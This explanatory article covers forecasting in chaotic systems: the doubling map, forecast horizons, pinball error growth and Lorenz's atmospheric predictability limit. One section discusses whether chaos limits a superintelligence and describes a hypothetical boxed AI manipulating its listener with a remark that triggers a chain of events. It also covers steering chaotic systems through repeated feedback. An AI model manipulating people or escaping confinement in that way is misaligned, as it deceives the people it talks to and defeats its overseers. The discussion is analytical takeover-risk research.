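# Point forecasts and probabilistic forecasts of sensitive systems, and the limits of frequencies for rare events

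## What are point forecasts, probabilistic forecasts and sensitive systems?

A point forecast names one future value or state, e.g. 14 degrees at noon on Thursday. A probabilistic forecast gives a probability to each possible outcome, e.g. a 70% chance that Thursday's noon temperature stays above 12 degrees and a 30% chance that it does not. Forecasters began with single values but have moved toward probabilities over the last few decades, and probabilistic forecasts are now the normal practice in epidemiology, energy and finance, according to *An Interval-Score ROC Curve for Assessment, Calibration and Ensembling of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2026). The choice between the two forms matters a great deal for sensitive systems, such as the atmosphere, which follow exact laws but magnify very small differences.

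### States, rules and trajectories

The state of a system is the full list of numbers that describes it at one moment. A pendulum's state is two numbers, its angle and its velocity. A weather model's state includes the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity at every point of a grid around the globe. A system is deterministic if its present state fixes all its later states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) describes this as only one history being consistent with a given state and the laws. The law can be written as a rule f that turns each state into the next, so a starting state x₀ gives x₁ = f(x₀), then x₂ = f(x₁), and so on. This sequence of states is called a trajectory.

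The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace took the whole universe to be a system of this kind. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (Laplace, 1902), the English translation of an essay that grew out of a 1795 lecture, he imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every body at one instant, and could do the calculation. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would know the future as well as the past. This is the ideal of a perfect point forecast. Laplace did not expect people to reach it, though he saw a faint likeness of it in astronomy, where Alexis Clairaut had worked out the return of Halley's comet in 1759. He held that a molecule of air follows a path as certain as a planet's, and that the two look different only because of our ignorance.

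For Laplace, probability is therefore "relative, in part to this ignorance, in part to our knowledge". He illustrated this with three urns, one holding only black balls and two holding only white. The probability a person gives to drawing a black ball from the third urn depends on what they know about the urns, even though its contents stay the same. Someone who knows nothing more gives one third, someone who has learned that the first urn holds white balls gives one half, and someone who knows that the first two hold white balls is certain of black.

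Laplace's comparison of the molecule with the planet leaves out how fast an error grows in each case. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that even if exact knowledge of the start would give the exact future, approximate knowledge of the start need not give even the approximate future. The reason is sensitive dependence, in which tiny differences between starting states grow into large ones. Henri Poincaré already had the idea when he wrote that a tenth of a degree, the size of an observational error, could change where a cyclone makes landfall. Sustained study began with a 1963 paper by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. Sensitive dependence is consistent with determinism, because the present state can fix the future even when someone with imperfect measurements cannot work that future out.

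### The doubling map

A system whose state is a single number x is enough to show the effect. The number can be anything from 0 up to but not including 1, and the rule is to double it and drop the whole-number part: x → 2x mod 1. So 0.3 becomes 0.6, and 0.6 doubles to 1.2, which becomes 0.2. In *From Deterministic Chaos to Anomalous Diffusion*, Klages (2008) splits the rule into two operations. The first stretches the interval to twice its length, which pulls neighbouring points apart. The second cuts the stretched interval in the middle and puts both halves back on the original interval, so no point escapes.

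The cut matters as much as the stretch. Under the rule x → 1.1x, neighbouring points also separate for ever, but the states grow toward infinity and the error stays the same small percentage of the state, so the system is easy to forecast.

Two starting points that differ by 0.001 develop as follows under the doubling map:

| Step | Start at 0.137 | Start at 0.138 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.001 |
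| 1 | 0.274 | 0.276 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.548 | 0.552 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.096 | 0.104 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.192 | 0.208 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.384 | 0.416 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 0.768 | 0.832 | 0.064 |
| 7 | 0.536 | 0.664 | 0.128 |
| 8 | 0.072 | 0.328 | 0.256 |
| 9 | 0.144 | 0.656 | 0.512 |
| 10 | 0.288 | 0.312 | 0.024 |

The gap doubles at every step until it exceeds half the interval. Another doubling would make it 1.024, more than the whole interval, and the cut happens to leave the two states only 0.024 apart at step ten. They don't stay close, because this new gap then starts doubling too. A forecaster who measured 0.137 when the true state was 0.138 would have a usable forecast for five or six steps and a worthless one at step nine.

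In binary, doubling x shifts its digits one place to the left, and the cut deletes the digit that has moved in front of the point. The numbers 0.137 and 0.138 share their first nine binary digits, 001000110, and differ in the tenth. After nine steps, that tenth digit is the first after the point, and it alone determines which half of the interval the state is in. Each step therefore uses up one binary digit of what the forecaster knew about the starting value.

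The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average exponential rate at which an infinitesimal error grows, so an error δ₀ becomes roughly δ₀e^(λn) after n steps. In a system with one variable, each step multiplies a tiny error by the slope of the rule f at the current state, so λ is the long-run average of ln|f′(x)| along the trajectory. The doubling map has slope 2 everywhere except at the cut, which gives λ = ln 2, or about 0.693 per step. Klages also works out the exponent for a map whose slope varies. The slope is 3/2 on the first two thirds of the interval and 3 on the last third, which gives λ = (2/3) ln(3/2) + (1/3) ln 3, or about 0.637.

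When the Lyapunov exponent is positive, the error grows exponentially, but only while it is small. In a bounded system the error soon reaches the size of the accessible state space, as the textbook ChaosBook notes, and can grow no further. The exponent, the initial error and the forecaster's tolerance determine the forecast horizon, which is the lead time after which the error exceeds that tolerance.

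### Attractor and invariant measure

We can still know something about a system after losing track of one trajectory. Many systems have an attractor, a set of states toward which trajectories from many different starts converge. The attractor of a pendulum with friction is the state of rest, and that of a clock hand is a loop. Lorenz's model has an attractor shaped like a butterfly, whose two wings can stand for two types of weather, such as mild and wet or cold and dry. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, found no agreement on the most useful definition and proposed his own, based on where trajectories probably end up. The attractor of the doubling map is the whole interval, because a typical trajectory comes arbitrarily close to every point in it.

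An invariant measure is a probability distribution over these states that the dynamics leaves unchanged. For the doubling map, the uniform distribution, in which the probability of an interval is its length, is invariant. *Examples of measure-preserving transformations*, from the University of Manchester, proves this. For example, a state can reach the interval from 0.2 to 0.3 in one step only from between 0.1 and 0.15 or between 0.6 and 0.65. Each of these two intervals is half as long as the target, so the target has the same probability after the step as before it. The same holds for every other interval.

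The map has other invariant measures besides the uniform one. It sends 1/3 to 2/3 and 2/3 back to 1/3, so a distribution with half its weight on each state also stays the same. Pereira notes in *Introduction to Ergodic Theory* that the map has infinitely many such periodic orbits. The uniform measure stands out because, by the ergodic theorem, it matches the histogram of visits along a typical trajectory.

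### The kinds of forecast, on one example

Suppose a forecaster knows only that the doubling map starts somewhere between 0.137 and 0.138, and treats every value in that range as equally likely. The forecaster could make a point forecast by running the rule once from 0.137 and announcing 0.288 for step ten, or by announcing the mean or median of the possible values at each step, which is the usual choice in statistical forecasting. A line through these means or medians is smoother than any real trajectory, and *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) warns against reading it as a path that the system might take. Meteorologists often call a point forecast a "deterministic forecast". ICPAC's *Deterministic Forecast*, a glossary entry from an East African climate centre, defines it as a single best guess with no attempt to represent uncertainty. The label describes the form of the forecast, so a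 forecaster can issue a deterministic forecast for a random process too.

A probabilistic forecast tracks the whole range of possible states. At step eight they run from 0.072 to 0.328, so the probability that the state is below one half is still 100%. At step nine they run from 0.144 to 0.656, and the probability falls to 70%. At step ten the stretched range covers the entire interval once and a short piece of it twice, and the probability is 51%. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) derives both kinds of forecast from one conditional distribution, i.e. the distribution of future states given what the forecaster knows now. A point forecast extracts a central value from it, and a probabilistic forecast keeps the range of possibilities.

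Forecasters can't compute exactly how a full distribution of atmospheric states changes over time, so they use an ensemble, a set of model runs from slightly different starting states, sometimes with varied models. *Introduction to chaos, predictability and ensemble forecasts*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), describes a set of 51 runs with slight changes to both the starting states and the model equations. A small ensemble for the doubling map might have ten members, starting at 0.1370, 0.1371 and so on up to 0.1379. At step ten, six of the ten are below one half, so the ensemble's estimate of the probability of being below one half is 60%. The exact value is 51%, and the estimate differs because the ensemble has so few members.

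Climatology is the long-run distribution of outcomes, used as a forecast that ignores the current state. For the doubling map, it is the uniform distribution, which always gives the lower half a probability of 50%. The exact forecast for step ten is barely different, so the initial measurement is almost useless for predicting whether the state will be in the lower half at that step. For weather, climatology comes from historical records of the place and season. Heninger and Johnson say that simulations become a worse guide than these records at about ten days. This is a rule of thumb, and the actual time depends on the quantity being forecast and how the forecast is scored.

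Relative frequency is the number of times an event occurred divided by the number of cases observed. Seven of the first ten states in the trajectory from 0.137 lie below one half, which is a relative frequency of 0.7, while climatology gives 0.5. A relative frequency from a short record can easily be this far off. Some philosophers and statisticians identify probability with relative frequency. *Eclectic Notes on Uncertainty, Information, and Classical Dynamics* (Chakraborty, 2024) lists this as one of five interpretations of probability.

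### Rare, measure zero and impossible

People use "it has practically no chance" for three quite different situations, and the doubling map has a clean example of each.

A rare event has a small but positive probability. Along a typical trajectory, the binary digits behave like independent tosses of a fair coin, a property set out in *Statistical Characterization of Erratic and Chaotic Processes through Their Extrema I. Thermodynamics* (2026). The state falls below 2⁻²⁰ when the next twenty digits are all 0, which has a probability of about one in a million. On a typical trajectory this happens about once every million steps on average, so a record of a thousand steps will almost certainly contain no such case.

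An event of measure zero has probability zero under a stated measure but can still happen. For example, the uniform measure gives probability zero to the state being exactly 1/3, because a single point has no length. Yet 1/3 is a possible state, and a trajectory that starts there alternates between 1/3 and 2/3 forever. Marco Taboga stresses in StatLect's *Zero-probability events* that when someone draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1, whichever number comes up had probability zero beforehand. The set of all fractions also has measure zero, although it is infinite and includes the starting points 0.137 and 0.138. The measure must be stated because an event can have probability zero under one measure but not under another. The other invariant measure, which puts half its weight on 1/3 and half on 2/3, gives the state 1/3 a probability of one half.

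An impossible event contains no outcomes. For example, no state of the doubling map below one quarter can move to one half or above in a single step, because doubling a number below one quarter gives a number below one half. This event has probability zero under every measure and will never occur, however long the system runs. A reader therefore cannot tell from a probability of zero alone whether an event is impossible or merely has measure zero. A relative frequency of zero is compatible with both cases, and also with a rare event that has positive probability.

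Three questions follow. Why do single predictions of a sensitive system fail, even when the forecaster has its exact equations? When should forecasters use probabilities instead, given that a single number is easier to use? What can we learn from a count of past cases about an event so rare that it may not be in the record?

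## Why does a point forecast fail even when the model is perfect?

Every forecast starts from measurements that contain some error. In a sensitive system, that error grows until the forecast is no longer useful. This happens even with a perfect model, one whose equations are exactly those of the system. No forecaster of a real system has such a model, but assuming one lets us separate the effect of measurement error from the effect of wrong equations.

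### How an error grows

In a system with one variable, each step multiplies a tiny error by the slope of the rule f at the current state. After n steps, an error of δ₀ in the starting state x₀ has therefore become:

|δₙ| ≈ |f′(x₀)| × |f′(x₁)| × … × |f′(xₙ₋₁)| × |δ₀|

The Lyapunov exponent λ is the long-run average of the logarithms of these slopes, so their product is roughly e^(λn). Writing t for the number of steps gives:

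δ(t) ≈ δ₀e^(λt)

The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, the largest error that the forecaster will tolerate. Setting δ₀e^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the forecast horizon:

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

The same formula appears in ChaosBook's *Geometry of chaos*, with the size of the whole system in place of Δ. For the doubling map, λ is ln 2, so a starting error of 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.1 give a horizon of 6.6 steps. This agrees with the trajectories that started at 0.137 and 0.138, which were 0.064 apart at step six and 0.128 apart at step seven.

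Because the forecast horizon depends on the logarithm of δ₀, better measurement extends it only slowly. Making the starting error ten times smaller always adds (ln 10)/λ steps, which is 3.3 steps for the doubling map. To double the horizon from 6.6 steps to 13.3, a forecaster must reduce the starting error from 0.001 to 0.00001.

Writing the number in binary shows the loss, because each doubling removes one digit. Suppose the true start is 0.137 and the forecaster's instrument gives only the first nine binary digits correctly. The question marks below stand for the unknown digits.

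| Step | What the forecaster knows of the state, in binary |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001000110??? |
| 1 | 0.01000110??? |
| 2 | 0.1000110??? |
| 3 | 0.000110??? |
| 6 | 0.110??? |
| 8 | 0.0??? |
| 9 | 0.??? |

At step eight the forecaster still knows which half of the interval the state is in, but at step nine every state in the interval is compatible with the measurement. Exact arithmetic doesn't help, because a computer that fills the unknown digits with zeros and doubles without error will still give a state of 0 from step nine on, whatever the true state is.

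The horizon also explains why Laplace could treat astronomy as the model for all prediction. ChaosBook points out that the solar system is itself chaotic, yet astronomers easily follow the planets from year to year. Sensitive dependence matters only when the horizon is much shorter than the period the forecaster cares about.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Collisions between round objects magnify errors very quickly, which made them an unlucky example for Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who used colliding spheres at the beginning of the 18th century to illustrate his faith in determinism. He wrote that anyone who knew the spheres' sizes, paths and directions could calculate how they would rebound, and that a mind with enough insight would see the future in the present "as in a mirror".

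In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), written for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, Jeffrey Heninger calculates how quickly small errors grow in an idealized game of pinball. The board is flat and frictionless, with three round disks of radius R at the corners of a triangle and a gap of at least L between any two. The ball moves at a constant speed and changes direction only when it hits a disk.

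Let b be the distance between the ball's path and a parallel line through the centre of the disk. The ball strikes the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ, and the bounce turns its direction by 2θ. Now imagine a second ball on a parallel path, displaced by a tiny distance db₀. It strikes the disk at a slightly different angle, and the difference is dθ = db₀/(R cos θ). The two balls therefore leave in directions that differ by 2dθ. They travel at least a distance L before the next disk, so they arrive there at least 2L dθ apart. Since cos θ is never more than 1:

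db₁ ≥ (2L/R) db₀

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5, so N bounces multiply it by at least 5ᴺ. Heninger starts with an error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the diameter of an atom. Twelve bounces multiply it by at least 5¹², or about 244 million, so it grows to at least 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits the next disk in the centre, the other misses it.

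The factor of 5 is a cautious figure. Most hits are off centre, which spreads the paths further, and Heninger also ignores any error in the ball's starting velocity. Taking the factor as exactly 5, the horizon formula gives the following results for a tolerance of 2 cm:

| Error in the starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
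| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 11.9 |

Each of the first two improvements makes the measurement a thousand times more precise and adds about four bounces before the ball becomes unpredictable. Heninger argues that the improvements have to stop near the last row. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, measuring the ball's position more precisely than this would make its velocity less certain, and the ball would become unpredictable after a similar number of bounces.

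The point forecast also fails if we describe the ball with quantum mechanics. The ball starts as a narrow wave packet, whose centre follows the classical path while its width grows at the classical Lyapunov rate. After twelve bounces the packet is several centimetres wide, and a bounce or two later it covers the whole board, so the equations give only the probability of finding the ball in each place. Heninger says he had difficulty finding a source that proves this growth rate, though he and others who know the field consider it obvious.

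### Why endless observation does not reveal the state

The pinball forecaster measures the ball once, but even an endless series of measurements wouldn't determine the present state of a typical chaotic system, though averaging many measurements of a table gives its length ever more exactly. Judd and Smith (2001), in *Indistinguishable states I*, proved this for a forecaster who has a perfect model and a noisy observation of the state at every past step, back to the infinite past.

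The proof compares two states, x and y, that the system might be in now. Each state has its own history, and each past observation helps to tell the two histories apart. If the measurement errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, an observation made when the histories were a distance b apart contributes b²/4σ² to a sum. If the sum is infinite, the observations distinguish x from y with probability one. The sum is infinite when the histories always stay the same distance apart, as they do for two possible lengths of a table. If the sum is finite, the observations may never distinguish x from y, and y belongs to the set of states indistinguishable from x.

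The sum is easy to work out on the doubling map. Suppose that x and y differ by b now and come from histories that took the same turns, i.e. that were in the same half of the interval at every earlier step. One step ago they differed by b/2, two steps ago by b/4, and so on. The contributions are therefore:

(b²/4σ²) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = b²/3σ²

The bracket adds up to 4/3, so the past observations together contribute only a third as much as the present one. For a sum S, Judd and Smith treat e⁻ˢ as the probability that the observations fail to distinguish the two states. This probability is 72% for states one standard deviation apart and 26% for states two standard deviations apart.

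Sensitive dependence thus causes two problems for the forecaster: nearby trajectories separate in the future, and because they were close together in the past, old observations are little help in distinguishing them.

Judd and Smith also tested the idea on the Ikeda map, a chaotic system with two variables from laser physics. They added errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 to simulated trajectories and then looked for the most likely final state. The typical error of that estimate was still about half the measurement error, and using records longer than about six steps hardly reduced it. The indistinguishable states lay along curves on the attractor. Many of these curves folded back on themselves, and in the case they examined closely, the probability had two separate peaks.

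In *Denoising Deterministic Time Series*, Lalley and Nobel (2006) proved that for many systems no procedure can recover the true states from observations with bell-curve errors. They also found a method that works if the errors never exceed a small limit. It averages observations from moments in the record when the observations just before and just after were similar. But the guarantee doesn't cover states near the beginning or end of the record, and a forecaster needs the last state. The forecaster doesn't yet have the later observations, which would be especially informative about that state because small differences would have grown large by then.

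Smith (2006), in *Predictability past, predictability present*, uses these results to describe a successor to Laplace's all-knowing intelligence. His "twenty-first century demon" has the true laws, unlimited computing power and an arbitrarily long record of inexact observations. She can't tell which of the indistinguishable states is the true one, so she can forecast only with probabilities. Even so, Smith writes, "the future would hold no surprises for her", because unlikely events happen just as often as she expects. If she gives an event a one-in-ten chance on a thousand separate occasions, it happens on about a hundred of them.

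The demon could also run the model from the single most likely starting state. Judd and Smith see no special value in that state, because its future can be quite different from that of the true state. A point forecast made this way would be good for a while and then fail, with nothing in the forecast to indicate when. Human forecasters are worse off than the demon because they have no perfect model, which Judd and Smith (2004) call "a fiction" in *Indistinguishable states II*. Errors in the equations can make the probabilities wrong as well.

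### What the Lyapunov exponent leaves out

The horizon formula is only approximate for a particular forecast, because the Lyapunov exponent is an average over a whole trajectory and the forecast covers only a short piece of one. This matters little for the doubling map, whose slope is 2 almost everywhere. The map with two slopes, whose exponent Klages worked out as 0.637, is more typical. If the forecaster will accept an error a thousand times larger than the starting error, the formula gives a horizon of about 11 steps for this map. But the forecast lasts 17 steps if the trajectory stays in the first two thirds of the interval, where the error grows by a factor of only 1.5 at each step, and six steps if it stays in the last third, where the error triples at each step. Most starting states fall between these extremes, and the forecaster can't tell from the exponent alone where today's state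 falls.

The exponent also describes infinitesimal errors, whereas real errors are finite. In some systems, perhaps including the atmosphere, small-scale errors grow much faster than large-scale ones, so better measurement may not extend the horizon beyond a fixed limit. In natural systems, nobody can observe the exponent directly, because it is a long-run quantity. ChaosBook calls the definition of chaos that relies on it "useless in practice".

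In *Disentangling Uncertainty and Error*, Smith (2000) argues that Lyapunov exponents limit predictability "only in the simplest mathematical examples", and that chaos places no a priori restriction on predictability. With a perfect model, a forecaster can calculate how any uncertainty in the starting state develops, and can work backwards from the accuracy wanted at a given time to the accuracy needed at the start. Smith traces this idea to the philosopher Karl Popper, who realised in 1956 that uncertain starting states would make forecasts fail even if the model were perfect. Popper called a model accountable if it could be used to calculate correctly how accurate the measurements must be for a desired forecast.

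For the doubling map, a forecaster who wants an error of at most 0.1 after 20 steps needs a starting error of at most 0.1/2²⁰, or about one ten-millionth. Measuring the starting state that precisely is difficult, but mathematically possible.

Chaos by itself sets no limit on how far ahead we can predict, but it does when combined with a smallest possible starting error. This is compatible with Heninger's claim that prediction beyond twelve bounces is impossible in principle. On the pinball board, a forecast that is good to 2 cm after 20 bounces requires a starting error of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ m, which is smaller than a proton, and the physics of measurement rules out that accuracy.

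### Can a superintelligence pass the horizon?

Heninger and Johnson use this combination to argue that some limits on prediction apply to every possible mind. They define a superintelligence as something with unlimited cognitive ability or computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics. Even with better instruments and equations, it could not remove thermal noise and quantum uncertainty, which a chaotic system would magnify until they affected things large enough to matter. The length of a useful forecast grows only with the logarithm of the starting measurement's precision, so extra intelligence soon helps very little. Heninger expects that a superintelligence might predict the pinball better than people after eight bounces, but would also fail after twelve.

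AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) expects intelligence to be much less useful wherever chaos makes prediction impossible, because planning depends on prediction. It suggests that this may apply to people, since single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. If parts of human behaviour are unpredictable in principle, a superintelligence might find it harder to manipulate someone precisely and over a long period. The paper describes the kind of story this argument is meant to challenge, in which an AI confined to a box makes a remark that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, setting off a chain of events too complicated for any human to follow.

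The argument about prediction is sound if the system magnifies microscopic errors to a size that matters. Heninger and Johnson say that whether the human brain as a whole does this is still unsolved. The inference from limited prediction to limited power is weaker. Heninger writes that without prediction "you cannot plan a strategy that allows you to perform consistently well", but he also reports that professional pinball players do perform consistently well. The limit of twelve bounces applies to a ball that nobody touches, whereas these players catch the ball with the flippers and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it, which keeps it away from the disks where its motion is chaotic.

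Several readers of Heninger and Johnson on LessWrong made a more general form of this objection. One noted that people deal with the weather partly by forecasting it and partly by finding ways to cope with whatever comes. Another replied that a well-designed AI would choose plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. A third argued that anyone who knows a sensitive system's dynamics and current state can steer it with a very weak influence.

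The doubling map shows how an agent can control a system beyond the forecast horizon. Suppose an agent wants the state to keep alternating between 1/3 and 2/3, and at each step can measure it to within 0.001 and shift it by up to 0.003. At each step, the agent measures how far the state has strayed from its target and shifts it back by that amount. Measurement error leaves a deviation of up to 0.001, which the next doubling increases to at most 0.002 before the agent corrects it again. The state stays within 0.002 of its target however long the process runs, although a forecast made with the same instrument would be worthless within about nine steps.

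The steering works only while the agent keeps correcting the system. If it stops, the remaining error doubles at every step and the state escapes within about ten steps. A reader on LessWrong made the same point about losing contact with a chaotic system, and also argued that other agents with faster feedback can cancel out a small push. So the reply doesn't make the story of the AI in the box plausible, because the AI's plan depends on a single remark and a long chain of events that it can't correct along the way. But the reply does show that a limit on prediction isn't necessarily a limit on skill. How much a superintelligence could achieve depends on how often it can observe and intervene, which can't be inferred from the number of bounces.

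A forecaster can also predict a lot about a chaotic system without following its trajectory. If someone launches many pinballs at the three disks from random positions, the fraction still bouncing between them falls exponentially, at a rate called the escape rate. For disks of radius 1 with their centres 6 apart, and a ball of speed 1, ChaosBook gives this rate to 31 decimal places, beginning 0.41033, so about a third of the remaining balls escape in each unit of time. *Pinball scattering*, a physics paper on the same game, reports that small disturbances can greatly change the angle at which a single ball leaves, but have much less effect on averages such as the mean time that balls stay trapped.

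Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of relatively simple chaotic systems are predictable, and think that a superintelligence could predict them better than people can. They mention two kinds of system in which even the statistics can be unpredictable. In a non-stationary system, the long-run distribution changes unpredictably. In a multistable system, different starting states lead to different long-run behaviour, so a small error in the starting state can leave the forecaster unsure which averages to expect.

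## Can better measurement extend the horizon without limit?

Better measurement can extend the horizon of the doubling map without limit, because every tenfold improvement adds the same 3.3 steps. Lorenz's 1963 three-variable model of chaos also has no fixed limit. But in 1969 he argued that in the atmosphere, each improvement may gain less time than the last, and the total may never pass a fixed limit.

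### Why smaller errors may gain less and less time

Unlike the 1963 model, the atmosphere has motions of many sizes. A low-pressure system about 1,000 km across contains clouds, and each cloud contains many small eddies. In a 1972 talk, Lorenz noted that errors in the position and strength of low-pressure systems double about every three days. Errors in single clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies double faster still. Because these motions affect one another, an error in an eddy spreads to its cloud and eventually to the whole low-pressure system.

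In the title of that talk, Lorenz asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. In his 1969 paper, he had proposed that two nearly identical states of such a fluid become as different as two randomly chosen ones within a finite time, "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". In *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, the climate physicist Tim Palmer (2024) draws on the talk's title to call this fixed limit "the real butterfly effect", distinguishing it from the simpler sensitive dependence of the 1963 model.

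Palmer illustrates the argument with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes 10 km wide and treats the air inside each box as uniform. Suppose that the observations are perfect, so this false uniformity is the only source of error, and that the model predicts low-pressure systems well for seven days. A bigger computer then allows the forecaster to halve the width of the boxes. The remaining errors are now in smaller motions. If errors there grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only half of seven days. The next halving adds a quarter of seven days, and so on:

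7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 7 × 2 = 14 days

The factor of one half is only an example. The actual factor depends on how the atmosphere's kinetic energy is distributed among motions of different sizes. Let k be the wavenumber, which is large for small motions, and let E(k) be the kinetic energy at that wavenumber. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, point out that only one combination of k and E(k) has the units of time, so the time that an error needs to saturate motions of a given size should be roughly:

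t(k) ≈ 1/√(k³E(k))

For the smaller motions in the atmosphere, E(k) is proportional to k^(−5/3), so t(k) is proportional to k^(−2/3). Motions half as large take 2^(−2/3), or 0.63, times as long. If E(k) were proportional to k^(−3), t(k) would be the same for every size, and each halving would add the same amount of time. The table applies the three factors to Palmer's starting value of seven days.

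| Number of times the boxes are halved | Horizon in days if every size takes equally long | Horizon if each halving takes 0.5 times as long | Horizon if each halving takes 0.63 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 14 | 10.5 | 11.4 |
| 2 | 21 | 12.3 | 14.2 |
| 3 | 28 | 13.1 | 15.9 |
| 10 | 77 | 14.0 | 18.8 |
| Without end | No limit | 14 | 18.9 |

Ten halvings would reduce the boxes from 10 km to about 10 m. By then, the two shrinking series would have almost reached their limits, and a finer model would gain almost nothing. The 18.9 days depends on the initial seven days, which is only Palmer's example, so it is not an estimate for the real atmosphere.

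Lorenz obtained the same factor of 0.63 from his model and expected the limit to disappear if E(k) were proportional to k^(−3). Leung and colleagues repeated his calculation for that case and also simulated the flow directly. In both the calculation and the simulation, the times were still slightly shorter for smaller motions, so the horizon remained finite.

With no starting error, the equations of a deterministic system give the exact future for ever. But in Palmer's example, any error, however small, leaves a horizon of less than 14 days. The horizon approaches 14 days as the error shrinks, and becomes infinite only when the error is exactly zero. This is called a singular limit because the value at the limit differs from the value approached. Palmer borrows an illustration from the physicist Michael Berry. Someone who bites into an apple and finds part of a maggot has eaten the rest of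 it, so the smaller the part, the more they have eaten. But if they find no maggot, they may have eaten none.

### Is the limit proved?

Lorenz's argument relies on a simplified model and on statistical assumptions about the errors, so it doesn't prove anything about the full equations of fluid motion, the Navier–Stokes equations. Palmer said in 2024 that "no one knows" whether the limit is a rigorous property of these equations. He related the question to the open problem of whether smooth three-dimensional flows always stay smooth.

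That problem now has an answer. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof by one of its AI systems that a flow can develop a singularity in finite time (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). A computer has checked the proof in the programming language Lean, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

Lei and Ren (2026), in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, give a shorter construction. A smooth force sets a resting fluid in motion. The total kinetic energy stays finite, but the greatest speed grows slightly faster than 1/√(1 − t) as the time t approaches 1, so it becomes infinite at t = 1. Lei and Ren add that Alpöge and Buckmaster have announced a singularity that forms without a force.

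None of this proves Lorenz's limit. While a flow stays smooth, its later states depend continuously on its starting state, so by reducing the starting error, a forecaster can make the error at any time before the singularity as small as desired. These singular flows are also special constructions, whereas Lorenz's claim is about ordinary turbulence. A proof would have to show that turbulent flows move apart by a fixed amount within a fixed time, no matter how close together they start.

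The new result rules out one way to disprove that the limit is a strict property of the equations. If every smooth flow stayed smooth, later states would always depend continuously on the initial state, and the limit could not be strict. Lei and Ren also mention a result that comes closer to a failure of prediction. Albritton, Brué and Colombo showed that a fluid initially at rest can develop in more than one way under the same force, but that force is singular at the starting moment.

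A proof might matter less to forecasters than it seems, as two-dimensional flows show. Mathematicians proved long ago that the error in such a flow at time T is at most L(T) times the starting error, where L(T) is finite and depends on the flow. A starting error below ε/L(T) is therefore enough to keep the error at time T below ε, so forecasters can in principle forecast as far ahead as they like.

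But Leung and colleagues show that L(T) is enormous for a flow with the atmosphere's distribution of energy. As a model includes smaller motions, L(T) grows exponentially, while the starting error shrinks much more slowly when it is confined to those motions. This continues until the model resolves motions so small that viscosity smooths them out, and atmospheric models are at least seven or eight orders of magnitude too coarse for that. The horizon is therefore finite in practice, even for equations that provably have no limit. Leung and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Palmer and others, which argued that, for the same reason, the mathematical status of the three-dimensional equations is irrelevant in practice.

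### Where the two weeks come from

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the two-week limit on weather forecasts, often attributed to Lorenz, to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues. Errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the global atmosphere, and extrapolating from this rate gave a limit of about two weeks. An error growing at this rate doubles 2.8 times in two weeks, becoming about seven times as large.

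In simple chaos, errors take a constant time to double, which doesn't imply a fixed limit on how far ahead we can forecast. If errors always doubled every five days, each tenfold reduction in the starting error would add 16.6 days to the forecast. Lorenz's 1969 model did give a limit, slightly over two weeks, because small errors grow faster than large ones in it. The model left out important processes, including friction and the mechanism by which temperature differences produce weather systems, a weakness Lorenz later acknowledged.

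More realistic models support the idea of diminishing returns. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 study by Zhang and colleagues, who found that a tenfold reduction in the starting error of current forecasts would extend skill in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. If errors always took five days to double, the same reduction would add more than 15 days to the current horizon. Other simulations, with grids fine enough to represent storm clouds, put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and over 20 days in the tropics. Two weeks is therefore a reasonable rough average for day-to-day weather, though Palmer notes that the horizon varies with the state of the atmosphere.

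### Do the smallest errors matter in practice?

Lorenz's argument is about a case in which the only remaining errors would be in very small motions. Today's forecasts also start with errors in the large motions. In a 2014 paper subtitled "why butterflies are not of practical importance", Dale Durran and Mark Gingrich argued that the errors in the large motions matter more.

A small percentage error in a large motion can be important because large motions have much more energy than small ones. If E(k) is proportional to k^(−5/3), the energy in motions of roughly one size is proportional to k^(−2/3), so motions 100 m across have only a hundredth of the energy of motions 100 km across. If a forecaster gets the winds of the larger motions wrong by 10%, the error has 1% of those motions' energy, which is as much as all the energy in the smaller motions. Perfect knowledge of every 100 m eddy would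 therefore be of little use to that forecaster.

Palmer describes current forecasts in similar terms. Observations are typically a few tens of kilometres apart, so errors in motions of a few kilometres start out almost as large as they can get. Errors in the large motions start small but begin growing almost immediately, so forecasters can still predict further ahead by measuring those motions better. Lorenz's limit would become the main obstacle only after those errors were much smaller. Leung and colleagues accept that both kinds of error limit forecasts, and say that how they interact needs more study.

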